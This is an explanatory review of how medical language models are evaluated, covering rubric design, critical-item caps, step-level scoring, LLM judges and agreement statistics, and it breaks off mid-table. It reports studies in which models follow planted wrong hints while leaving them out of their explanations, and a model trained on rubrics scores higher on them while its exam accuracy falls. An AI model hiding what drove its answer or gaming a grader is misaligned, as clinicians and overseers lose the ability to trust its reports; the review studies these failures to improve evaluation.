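In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tested three models on five difficult clinician-written scenarios, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital with no vascular surgeon. The clinicians drafted an ideal answer to each scenario and derived 184 criteria in total, weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). The table shows how many each model met.

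| Weight | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27.3% | 34.1% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 21 | 23.8% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 41.7% |

Ismail and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical priority, but in their counts the models missed critical items about as often as moderately important ones. Across the three models, the pass rate was 36% at weight 3, 33% at weight 4 and 35% at weight 5. The claimed inversion depends on just ten trivial items.

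That is still a concern, because a careful clinician would get the critical items right first. In one scenario, a patient admitted with heart failure had a BNP level that fell from 1,240 to 680. BNP is a blood marker that rises when the heart is overloaded, so the fall was evidence against continuing fluid overload. All three models kept the admission diagnosis and missed this evidence.

The pass rates are low partly because Ismail and colleagues kept a scenario only if the three models averaged below 60% on it. They also report that, of the 108 critical criteria, there were 55 that no model met, but 33 of those 55 come from a single obstetric scenario. In the other four scenarios, 22 of the 70 critical criteria (31%) were met by none of the models.

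### Separate scores for safety and effectiveness

Reporting separate scores for safety and effectiveness is another way to stop an answer's good points from hiding its dangerous ones. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses 17 safety criteria, such as recognising critical illness and avoiding fatal drug interactions, and 13 effectiveness criteria, such as following guidelines. Specialists wrote and reviewed its 2,069 open-ended questions across 26 hospital departments.

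Eight of the safety criteria concern absolute contraindications, and an answer scores either 1 or 0 on each. Giving codeine to a child scores 0 however good the rest of the answer is. An answer can earn partial credit on criteria that require more judgment. If three rules for a patient with kidney disease are worth 5, 4 and 3 points and the answer satisfies only the 5-point rule, it scores 5/12, or 0.42. The overall score then weights each question from 1 to 5 by clinical risk.

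The six models averaged 54.7% on safety and 62.3% on effectiveness, and scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, scored highest on both, with 0.912 for safety and 0.861 for effectiveness. Every general-purpose model scored lower on safety than on effectiveness.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the safety of general-purpose models lags behind their effectiveness. That doesn't follow directly, because the two tracks contain different questions and the safety track uses all-or-nothing scoring more often. Comparisons between models within one track are more reliable, but they also need care. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, which developed MedGPT. DeepSeek-R1 was both the grader and one of the models tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 0.10 for diagnosing common conditions, which looks more like a technical fault than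 a lack of medical knowledge.

Scoring safety and effectiveness separately is sound regardless of these results. But Wang and colleagues also publish a combined total, in which a strong effectiveness score can again make up for a weak safety score.

### Covering a topic and getting it right

A checklist can go wrong if it gives credit just for mentioning a topic. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between mentioning a topic and getting it right in long professional documents. Its 11 tasks span nine fields and include writing clinical notes and explaining a diagnosis. For each checklist item, a language model extracted the relevant passage from the answer and from an expert's reference document. Another model then judged whether the two passages matched.

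The models produced something for more than 67% of the checklist items, but the best average F1 was 26.8%. (Jiang and colleagues cite 33.4% from what appears to be a later version.) On clinical notes, no model exceeded 26.1%. These models are old, and the matching was strict. An item loses precision if the answer includes a correct detail that the expert left out. The true gap between coverage and correctness is therefore probably smaller, but an answer can still cover every expected heading and be wrong under most of them.

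Medical rubrics have the same weakness. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks and inserted a single clinical error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. They used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and omitted steps. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs and found in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or management.

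On every benchmark, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the damaged one. Farrow and colleagues report the probability that the original scores higher, counting ties as half, so 0.5 would mean that the rubric doesn't distinguish the two. On HealthBench the probability was 0.599, which means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. On HealthBench Professional it was close to 0.5, perhaps because the rubrics in this sample had only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 for HealthBench.

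Some of the ties may be harmless, since the original answers could contain their own errors and not every inserted error was serious. But the errors that the rubrics detected worst included wrong doses and numerical thresholds, which clinicians strongly agreed mattered.

Criteria worked best when they named the fact that the error altered. In a separate experiment with very specific rubrics, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked medical facts, and ties on the hardest errors rose from 3.6% to 39%. But no rubric author can anticipate every wrong dose, so an answer with a high score may still contain dangerous errors.

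Developers now also train models on rubrics. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, describes a medical model whose training included 10,000 conversations with rubrics written by another language model. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 23.8 to 51.5, without a loss on multiple-choice medical exams. The report also cites an earlier project in which similar training raised the HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 while accuracy on a difficult medical exam fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. A model can evidently learn to satisfy rubrics while its medical knowledge gets worse, so evaluators should also test rubric-trained models with measures other than rubrics.

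### How to write the items

Most of these problems are easier to prevent when wording the items than to fix when scoring. The table uses the earlier example of the man with the sudden headache.

| Weak item | Better item | What the change achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Handles urgency well (0 to 5) | Tells him to go to an emergency department now | A grader can answer yes or no |
| Discusses blood thinners | Asks whether he takes a blood thinner | A passing mention no longer earns credit |
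| Gives safe advice about pain relief | Recommends aspirin (negative, critical) | The grader looks for a named mistake |
| Sends him to hospital and tells him not to drive | Two separate items | A reply that does only one gets the right credit |
| Mentions his blood test results | States that his platelet count is 45, which is low | The item checks the fact as well as the topic |

Yes-or-no items make graders more consistent. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing graded ratings with yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement between 12 grading models by 0.45. That figure doesn't correct for agreement by chance, so the real gain is uncertain.

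Jiang and colleagues also propose classifying the facts in each case as required, optional or prohibited, and scoring completeness separately from correctness. Separate scores distinguish a reply that covers four of five required points and gets all four right from one that covers all five but gets one dangerously wrong. Nobody has yet validated these design proposals as a whole.

Under the rubric instructions in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a benchmark that uses health records, items should describe a clinical result instead of the tool an AI agent used to reach it, and should quote values from the record. The instructions also call for at least one item per safety-critical decision to check that a particular dangerous recommendation is absent. If the right conclusion is debatable, the item should test the reasoning instead.

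Rubric items that prohibit an act take the most imagination to write. Farrow and colleagues added one for each of their 13 types of error, and the new items detected 86% of needless emergency referrals and 62% of wrong treatments. They also caused false alarms, as the grader often flagged genuine studies as invented, especially recent ones. Such items work less well outside the experiment, where the rubric's author doesn't know which errors to expect. Evaluators can base these items on mistakes that models made in a pilot test, if they also include mistakes that no model has made yet.

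### Should one critical failure fail the case?

Jiang and colleagues recommend caps because completeness "cannot be scored as a simple proportion of covered items". Some failures can't be offset by strengths elsewhere. If a reply fails to send a man with a brain haemorrhage to hospital, a clear explanation doesn't make up for it, and an average that lets one offset the other will mislead whoever buys the system. A cap also avoids the dispute over exact weights, as NOHARM's severe-harm rate does.

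The main objection to a cap is that one item can decide a case, and physicians may disagree about that item. In the obstetric scenario in Ismail and colleagues' test, for example, the patient has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. One critical item requires the answer to say labetalol, a common treatment, is *relatively* contraindicated in asthma, meaning that doctors should weigh the risk and may still use it. All three models called it contraindicated outright and failed the item.

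Ismail and colleagues have evidence for their view, since 18.5% of women with both conditions received intravenous labetalol in one study. But the drug's US label lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication, and an answer that chooses another effective drug is unlikely to harm the patient. With a cap, all three answers would score zero for being somewhat too cautious. That one item would change the pass rate by 20 percentage points in a test of five scenarios, but by only 0.2 points in a test of 525, unless the same disputed standard appeared in many cases.

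Caps also become unworkable when a rubric marks too many items as critical. Ismail and colleagues' scenarios have between 12 and 38 critical items each. A system that got each item right 95% of the time, independently, would pass the scenario with 12 in 54% of attempts and the one with 38 in 14%. With too many critical items, nearly every system would fail nearly every case, and the results would no longer separate good systems from bad ones.

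A cap also makes grading mistakes more damaging. Suppose a grader wrongly marks the emergency item as unmet in 5% of replies. A perfect reply to the man with the headache would then lose an average of 1.7 points out of 100 under ordinary scoring and 5 points with a cap. With three critical items, each independently mismarked at that rate, about 14% of perfect replies would fail.

A developer could avoid the cap by building a model that sends everyone to the emergency department, so the test also needs cases where an emergency referral is wrong and loses points.

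These objections are reasons to use caps sparingly, but they don't justify going back to plain totals. A sensible rule would allow one to three critical items per case, and only where several physicians independently agree that failing the item could seriously harm the patient. Evaluators can then report the share of cases with a critical failure separately from the ordinary score. They should also recalculate the results without each disputed item. If the ranking of two systems depends on whether labetalol is relatively or absolutely contraindicated in asthma, the test hasn't shown that either system is safer.

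## Checking the reasoning steps as well as the conclusion

If a rubric covers only the final answer, a correct answer reached by luck gets full marks. For example, a doctor might want to know whether a 60-year-old man with fatty liver disease may have a badly scarred liver. A common score for this, FIB-4, multiplies his age by his level of AST, a liver enzyme. It then divides the result by his platelet count times the square root of his level of ALT, another liver enzyme. With an AST of 80, an ALT of 64 and platelets of 150, his score is 60 × 80 / (150 × 8) = 4.0. Doctors often refer patients who score above 2.67 to a specialist.

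Now suppose the system takes the platelet count from an old report by mistake. If the old count was 130, the score comes out at 4.6 and the system still refers him. If it was 250, the score is 2.4 and he may stay at home. The system makes the same mistake in both cases, but a test that checks only the conclusion would catch it only in the second.

### How errors in the steps combine

Small error rates add up over several steps. If each of six steps has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, all six are right in only 74% of cases (0.95⁶).

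Errors at different steps are rarely independent, because a system that misunderstands a case at the start tends to get several steps wrong. A system that gets each of six steps right in 95% of cases could get all six right in anywhere from 70% to 95% of cases. The figure is 70% if no two errors fall in the same case, and 95% if all the errors fall in the same cases. Evaluators therefore have to count the cases with no errors directly.

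Later steps can also repair earlier ones. For example, an agent that misreads a dose may catch the error when the ordering software shows a warning. In the independent example, 26% of cases contain at least one faulty step. If half of those still end in the right conclusion, the system is right in 87% of cases, and about 15% of its correct conclusions come after a faulty step. A system that catches its own mistakes is safer than one that doesn't, but evaluators have to examine the steps to tell whether it caught a mistake or two errors happened to cancel out.

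### Staged cases and premature closure

Evaluators can check the steps by revealing a case in stages and asking a question at each stage. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* with 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. They asked 21 models for the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, and ran every case three times. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4.

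The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the early findings. Failure rates on the differential often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues attribute this to premature diagnostic closure, settling on one diagnosis while others are still plausible. Premature closure is dangerous because the differential determines which tests come next. A model that settles on heartburn in a man with chest pain may never suggest the test that would reveal his heart attack.

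The 80% failure rate makes performance look worse than it was, because the questions were "select all that apply" and an answer failed if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one. A model with an independent 85% chance of judging each of ten options correctly would fail 80% of such questions. Average accuracy, which evidently gave partial credit, was only about 21 percentage points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses.

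The failure rate is also weak evidence of closure, because a list fails if it is too long as well as if it is too short. Counting the serious conditions that a model left off its list would measure closure more directly. The test conditions may also have lowered the scores. The researchers switched off optional reasoning settings and web search, and a single medical student graded each response.

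Rao and colleagues combine the stages into one score, PrIME-LLM. They plot the accuracy in five domains as the corners of a pentagon and measure its area. For a model with the same accuracy in every domain, the score is that accuracy squared, so 90% becomes 0.81 and 80% becomes 0.64. The score and raw accuracy rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the new score mostly stretches the scale, although the researchers write that it reveals differences that raw accuracy obscures. The separate results for each stage are more useful for finding where a model fails.

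### Comparing the steps with expert reasoning

Evaluators can also let a model reason freely and compare its reasoning with an expert's. Jiang and colleagues describe two such tests. One of them, MedR-Bench, has 957 diagnosis cases and 496 treatment cases, with reference reasoning taken from published case reports. Models tested on it wrote mostly accurate steps but left out critical ones, so evaluators need to measure both precision and recall for steps.

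MedThink-Bench has 500 difficult questions from ten medical domains. Experts wrote out the reasoning for each question, and an LLM judge checks a model's explanation against each point in that reasoning. The paper that introduced it, *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, notes that a model can reach the correct diagnosis without citing guideline evidence or considering a full differential. The judge's scores correlated strongly with those of experts, but Jiang and colleagues caution that correlation is not agreement, since a judge that scored every explanation ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

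*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that breaks the reasoning into six stages. Physicians wrote its 1,536 items in Chinese and linked every medical claim in the grading criteria to a passage in a source document. In 365 of the items, the model receives a real patient's laboratory report and must identify the clinical problem itself. One of these items concerns the risk of liver scarring in fatty liver disease, as in the FIB-4 example. The table gives ten models' results on these 365 items.

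| Stage | Average score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Picks out the relevant clinical information | 77% | 58–88% |
| Does the calculation | 39% | 19–62% |
| States the rule that applies and names its source | 17% | 9–34% |
| Applies the rule to the patient | 37% | 21–70% |
| Makes the recommendation | 16% | 8–25% |
| Avoids a list of critical errors | 96% | 93–98% |

Every model correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, so knowledge of guidelines was not the problem. The models lost most of their points when they weren't told which guideline to use.

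Every model scored higher for applying a rule than for stating it, although stating it should come first. This is probably because the stating stage also requires a named source. A doctor who refers the man with a FIB-4 score of 4.0 without quoting the guideline has done him no harm. Scores also rose when the researchers asked two of the models for more detailed replies, so some of the "missing" steps may be ones that a model didn't write down.

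The 96% score for avoiding critical errors is the figure most likely to mislead a buyer. It is the share of penalty points that a model avoided, so a blank answer would score 100%. The 16% score for recommendations is a better indicator of whether patients would get the care they need.

Step scores are also less certain than conclusion scores, because experts disagree more about them. When Zhao and colleagues compared each physician's grading with a reference based on the other physicians, kappa for the step of applying evidence was between 0.48 and 0.69. Small differences between models' scores on that step are therefore weak evidence that one model is better at it.

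### Steps that disqualify a correct answer

Evaluators can list the steps that a safe investigation must not contain, instead of comparing every step with a reference. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that audit hospital records. Clinicians developed 25 scenarios, and the researchers applied each to 30 patients, for a total of 750 cases. In one scenario, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the record with software tools and answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous".

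For each scenario, clinicians also wrote four to nine required steps and three to eight prohibited ones. For instance, an agent must not infer from a billing code alone that something happened, or treat the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time the scan took place. "Defect-free accuracy" counts a verdict only if it is correct and the agent took no prohibited step. This works like a cap on critical items, but applies to the investigation instead of the answer.

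All 16 systems lost between 4.8 and 14.8 percentage points under this rule. The table shows six of them. Its last column is the share of unresolvable cases in which the system gave a definite yes or no.

| System | Correct verdict | Correct, with no prohibited step | Share of correct verdicts lost | Definite answer when the record could not support one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 6% | 38.7% |
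| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 11% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% | 67.5% | 8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 20% | 21.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 17% | 55.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy is within four points of the leader's. But one in five of its correct verdicts came with a prohibited step, so it falls below all the Claude and GPT systems in the table when the reasoning steps are checked too. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also change places. Gemini 3.1 Pro was, however, the best of the 16 systems at withholding a verdict when the record couldn't settle the question. A hospital that wants an agent to pass doubtful cases to a person might reasonably care more about that ability.

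A system can identify missing evidence and still give the wrong verdict, as one case shows. A patient with cirrhosis came into hospital confused, with fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid is a dangerous but treatable cause of confusion, and the record contains no test for it, so the right verdict was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer anyway, and seven of those stated that there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that a likely cause had never been investigated, but still answered "no".

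The three systems that gave the right verdict had taken none of the required steps, but they had taken no prohibited ones either, so defect-free accuracy gives them full credit. The measure detects wrong steps in an investigation but not missing ones, and the 96% in the laboratory benchmark has much the same limitation. Chatrath and colleagues also report a process score that rewards the required steps, and a buyer needs both measures.

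Part of the drop may come from grading errors. An LLM judge reads each trajectory to decide which steps the agent took, and a panel of five judges disagreed on 16% of the criteria. Like any cap, this rule magnifies grading mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged each of five prohibited steps 1% of the time, that would account for nearly all of GPT-5.5's loss but only a quarter of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The large differences between systems are therefore more believable than the small ones.

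The reference verdicts have a similar weakness. Three AI systems produced most of them by majority vote, and two of those systems ran GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also being tested. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 70 verdicts and agreed with 64.

### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Many steps in clinical reasoning involve revising a judgment in light of a new fact. A script concordance test isolates that step. The test-taker reads a hypothesis and a new piece of information, then rates how likely the hypothesis has become, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experts provides the answer key, and an answer usually earns credit according to how many of them chose it. If 12 experts chose +1 and six chose +2, then +1 earns a full point and +2 earns half a point.

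Suppose a breathless patient has a 20% chance of a clot in the lung, and the doctor then finds a sign that is twice as common in people with a clot as in people without one. The odds go from 1:4 to 2:4, and the chance rises to 33%. That is a good reason to order a scan, but it doesn't confirm a clot. A model that treats such a sign as near proof may stop looking for pneumonia.

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 such items from ten international datasets. According to Jiang and colleagues, the models chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely chose 0, the answer for information that changes nothing. Even models built for reasoning scored much lower on these items than on ordinary exams.

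This result is stronger evidence of premature closure than the failure rates on the staged cases, because it measures the direction of the error. But it covers only answers on a five-point scale, and a model that overuses the ends of the scale could still write a balanced plan. Jiang and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from a 2026 comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, in which an advanced model matched or exceeded several hundred physicians on text-based triage and reasoning under uncertainty.

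### When "possible" becomes definite

A model can also drop expressions of doubt when it rewrites a document. An agent may do this early, for example when it summarises a long record and then works from the summary. If "possible clot" becomes "clot" in the summary, the agent may order a blood thinner several steps later, and each step after the summary will look reasonable.

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,200 hospital documents and used software to mark 9,184 findings together with the words that show how certain the writer was. Three small or older models then summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it for the patient.

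When a finding survived the rewriting, the models kept its original level of certainty only 34% to 46% of the time. They turned 38% to 45% of the surviving findings into plain statements of fact, and hardly ever made a finding sound less certain. Telling them to preserve uncertainty helped, but they still kept the original level of certainty at most 62.5% of the time. The models do seem able to recognise doubt. When the researchers asked one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the certainty of individual findings, it was right 78% of the time.

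These figures probably overstate the danger. More than a third of the marked findings are definite negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the results aren't only about doubtful diagnoses. Du and colleagues found that 82% of a checked sample of the markings were correct. If the software recognises doubt from a fixed list of phrases, as it did when marking the originals, it may also miss a faithful paraphrase such as "we can't be sure yet". A physician could settle this by reading a few hundred of the supposed losses. Even if half of them were false, the models would still be presenting roughly one finding in five as fact.

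### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

All these methods evaluate what a model writes or does, but none shows that the written reasoning produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a model can write a convincing explanation for an answer it reached in some other way.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers depend on the reasoning they give. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 MedQA exam questions and asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The researchers take this as a sign that models often make up the reasoning after reaching an answer.

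The test supports a weaker conclusion than that, because it deletes evidence from the question, not parts of the reasoning. One question describes a baby with a rare inherited immune disorder, who has repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The first deletion removes the words "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentions that he has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections. A good paediatrician would give the same answer with or without the deleted words. Exam questions are full of clues that point the same way, so the 10% may mostly measure how much the clues overlap. Deleting several clues at once would be more informative.

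Removing steps lowered accuracy for all three models, as one would expect if they were using the evidence they quoted. The researchers write that removing steps helped accuracy more often than it harmed it, but that is true only of the percentages, which are taken from groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers and 92 right ones. Deletions corrected 31% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the right ones, so an average deletion corrected about 2.5 answers and spoiled about 4.6.

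More direct tests exist outside medicine. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes experiments that cut short or corrupt the reasoning text, and others that replace parts of a model's internal state while it runs. Its own method makes changes that should produce one specific new answer. Getting that answer is stronger evidence than getting any different answer, because almost any disturbance can make a model do worse. Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that intervenes on a model's internal state in this way.

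### Misleading hints

Hints give clearer evidence of unfaithful explanations. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to each question, naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. A search found no mention of the hint in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, but followed it about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it.

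When the model follows the hint, it is partly complying with the user, who has told it what the answer is. Omitting the hint from the explanation is harder to excuse, because a physician who read that explanation would see medical arguments for a wrong diagnosis and no mention of the hint that led to it.

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues built a larger test of the same kind. They added seven types of misleading hint, each in two versions, to 1,804 medical questions, producing about 27,000 prompts including the unaltered questions. They scored seven models on accuracy, faithfulness of reasoning and resistance to the hints, then plotted safety against performance. No model got past the 45° diagonal that the researchers treat as ideal. The open model QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°.

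An angle on such a plot is hard to interpret. If it depends only on the ratio of the two scores, a model that scores 40% on both would have the same 45° angle as one that scores 90% on both. Ji and colleagues note that QwQ-32B did not beat the other models on performance.

### Sound but unusual reasoning

Step scoring can give a good clinician a lower score for original reasoning. Two doctors may reach the same safe plan through different steps, and if the checklist is based on one doctor's steps, the other will lose points.

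*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe a strict comparison can be. It tested 18 models on 107 tasks with medical images and five software tools, and clinicians approved a reference sequence of tool calls for each task. The best model got the final answer right in 31.54% of the tasks, but no model passed the strictest check of the whole sequence on any task. Taken literally, that would mean that every correct answer came from a faulty process.

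Unusual but sound reasoning probably explains only a small part of that result. Most of the failures were technical, such as badly formed tool calls, stopping too early or choosing the wrong tool. When the researchers told the models which tool to use next, accuracy rose by up to 35 points, so the errors along the way did lead to wrong answers. Still, a test that no model passes can't distinguish a reckless agent from one that took a different but sensible route.

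The objection is much weaker against prohibited steps. An agent in CliniCARE-Bench can search the record in any order, as long as it doesn't claim to have ruled out an infection nobody tested for. Required steps need more care. They should name a fact the agent has to establish and leave the method open, and physicians should read the cases where the conclusion was right but the step score was low. It would also help to have physicians take the test, because a step isn't necessary if experienced doctors with good results often fail it. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Chatrath and colleagues included such a comparison with physicians.

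### When an unfaithful explanation still matters

Safety evaluators should check the written reasoning even if it may not show how the model reached its answer, because other people read it. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. If an explanation falsely states that a patient has no allergies, a nurse may copy that into the record, whether or not the statement affected the model's answer.

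An agent's actions also matter. The log shows whether the agent skipped a search or ordered a drug for the wrong patient, even if the agent's account of its reasons is false. Evaluators can therefore check actions, and any statement that a person or a later step will rely on, without first determining whether the explanation is faithful.

Evaluators can't treat a well-argued explanation as evidence that the system will handle the next patient correctly. To test that, they have to change the case and check how the answer responds. If a system gives the platelet count as its reason for referring the man with fatty liver disease, an evaluator can raise the count from 150 to 300, which lowers his score from 4.0 to 2.0, and see whether the system still gives the same advice for the same stated reason.

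## Grading answers with a language model

A physician who spent 30 seconds checking answers against each of HealthBench's 48,562 rubric criteria would need about 400 hours to grade one model once. Evaluators therefore usually use an LLM judge, which can also repeat the grading cheaply whenever a developer releases a new version.

The judge's prompt contains the case, the answer and grading instructions, and may also include a rubric, a reference answer, passages from guidelines or an agent's trajectory. The judge returns a label or a score in a format that software can read, often with a short reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes four common tasks: scoring one answer against a rubric, choosing the better of two answers, checking facts against a reference, and assigning a safety label. The review also warns that a judge may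 prefer the first answer in a pair, a longer answer, a fluent answer with weak reasoning, or an answer from a related model. Evaluators can reduce these biases by shuffling the order, hiding which model wrote each answer and controlling for length.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. In 36 of them the researchers did not test for bias, and in 13 no human expert took part.

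### How high agreement can hide missed dangers

Researchers who do test a judge usually report how often it agrees with physicians. Suppose physicians have read 1,000 answers and found 50 of them unsafe. The judge flags 20 of those 50 and also flags 10 safe answers. It agrees with the physicians on the 20 unsafe answers it flagged and the 940 safe answers it passed, so agreement is 96% even though the judge missed 60% of the unsafe answers.

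Kappa removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The physicians label 5% of the answers unsafe and the judge labels 3% unsafe. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15% of the answers and on "safe" for 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15%. Chance agreement is therefore 92.3%, and kappa is (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.48. Researchers often call that "moderate" agreement, which is a better warning than 96%, but a reader still can't see from it what the judge gets wrong. The table adds a second judge and a third that labels every answer safe.

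| | Judge A | Judge B | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers caught, of 50 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| False alarms, of 950 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Agreement | 96% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe answers missed | 60% | 10% | 100% |

Judges A and B have the same kappa, but A misses 30 unsafe answers and B misses five. Kappa gives a missed unsafe answer no more weight than a false alarm, so B's extra false alarms offset its better detection. B is more useful for most safety work, because a physician can read 125 flagged answers and dismiss the false alarms, but nobody rereads the answers a judge has passed.

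The prevalence-adjusted version of kappa is 2 × agreement − 1. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside ordinary kappa because it depends less on how common each label is. That may be reasonable for the paper's task, where correct and incorrect answers are both common. It is a bad choice for rare dangers because, as the table shows, it ranks the judge that passes every answer above Judge B.

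Comparisons with human agreement can also mislead when the LLM judge is compared with the physicians' majority verdict but the physicians are compared with each other. A majority verdict smooths out individual mistakes, so almost anyone will agree with it more than with a single physician. In the German study, ten physicians marked answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61, while the best of nine LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority verdict. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the average kappa was 0.71, so the judge was close to a typical physician but not better.

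### Planting errors in an agent's trajectory

An evaluator must know where the errors are to measure what a judge misses. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, therefore planted errors in trajectories from MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in a virtual health record. An agent gets up to eight rounds to search the record or submit orders, which the server acknowledges but doesn't save. A program then compares the agent's answers with reference answers and checks its orders against rules.

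Ghafouri ran two agents on these tasks and on 15 more about replacing potassium or magnesium, because only three of the original tasks require a medication order. A run counted as correct only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checked each step. Ghafouri used scripted runs to supply missing correct ones, including 32 of the 34 with medication orders. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty trajectories by copying the 193 correct ones and putting one error in each copy. The errors included getting a dose wrong by a factor of ten, using the wrong patient's record, and skipping a required blood test.

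Six open-weight LLM judges graded the correct and faulty versions separately. The main measure was paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty run − pairs where it flags only the correct run) / all pairs

A judge's discrimination is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of their correct counterparts it flags. A judge that flags 90% of the faulty runs but also 85% of the correct counterparts has a discrimination of only 0.05. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the judge flags faulty and correct runs equally often.

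When the judges were given only the task and the final answer and had to give an overall verdict, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. The table shows how more evidence helped when the prompt required them to check every step.

| What the judges received | Discrimination, errors that left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, errors that changed it | Correct runs flagged | Most severe errors missed |
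|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
| The agent's queries and orders as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
| The record's replies as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

The −0.01 was inevitable because a judge that sees only the final answer can't distinguish two versions with the same final answer. The 0.00 beside it is more informative because the text did differ in that case. An agent might report a potassium level of 4.1 when the record shows 3.1, but a judge without the record can't determine which is right. Adding the record's replies raised discrimination for such misreported values by 0.64.

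The last column could easily mislead a buyer, because sensitivity is only meaningful alongside the false-alarm rate. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 79% of the most severe errors. But all 12 of those errors left the final answer unchanged, so the judges saw the same text for the correct versions and must have flagged those about as often. Judges that also saw the queries and orders flagged all 12 errors, but they also flagged 39% of the correct runs.

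Reading the agent's reasoning did not help overall and lowered discrimination for misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps a confident explanation makes a wrong number look checked.

The next table compares the average judge, given the full trajectory, with two programs: the benchmark's own grader, which has the reference answers, and the stricter step checker.

| Planted error | Number | Benchmark's grader | Step checker | Average judge |
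|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
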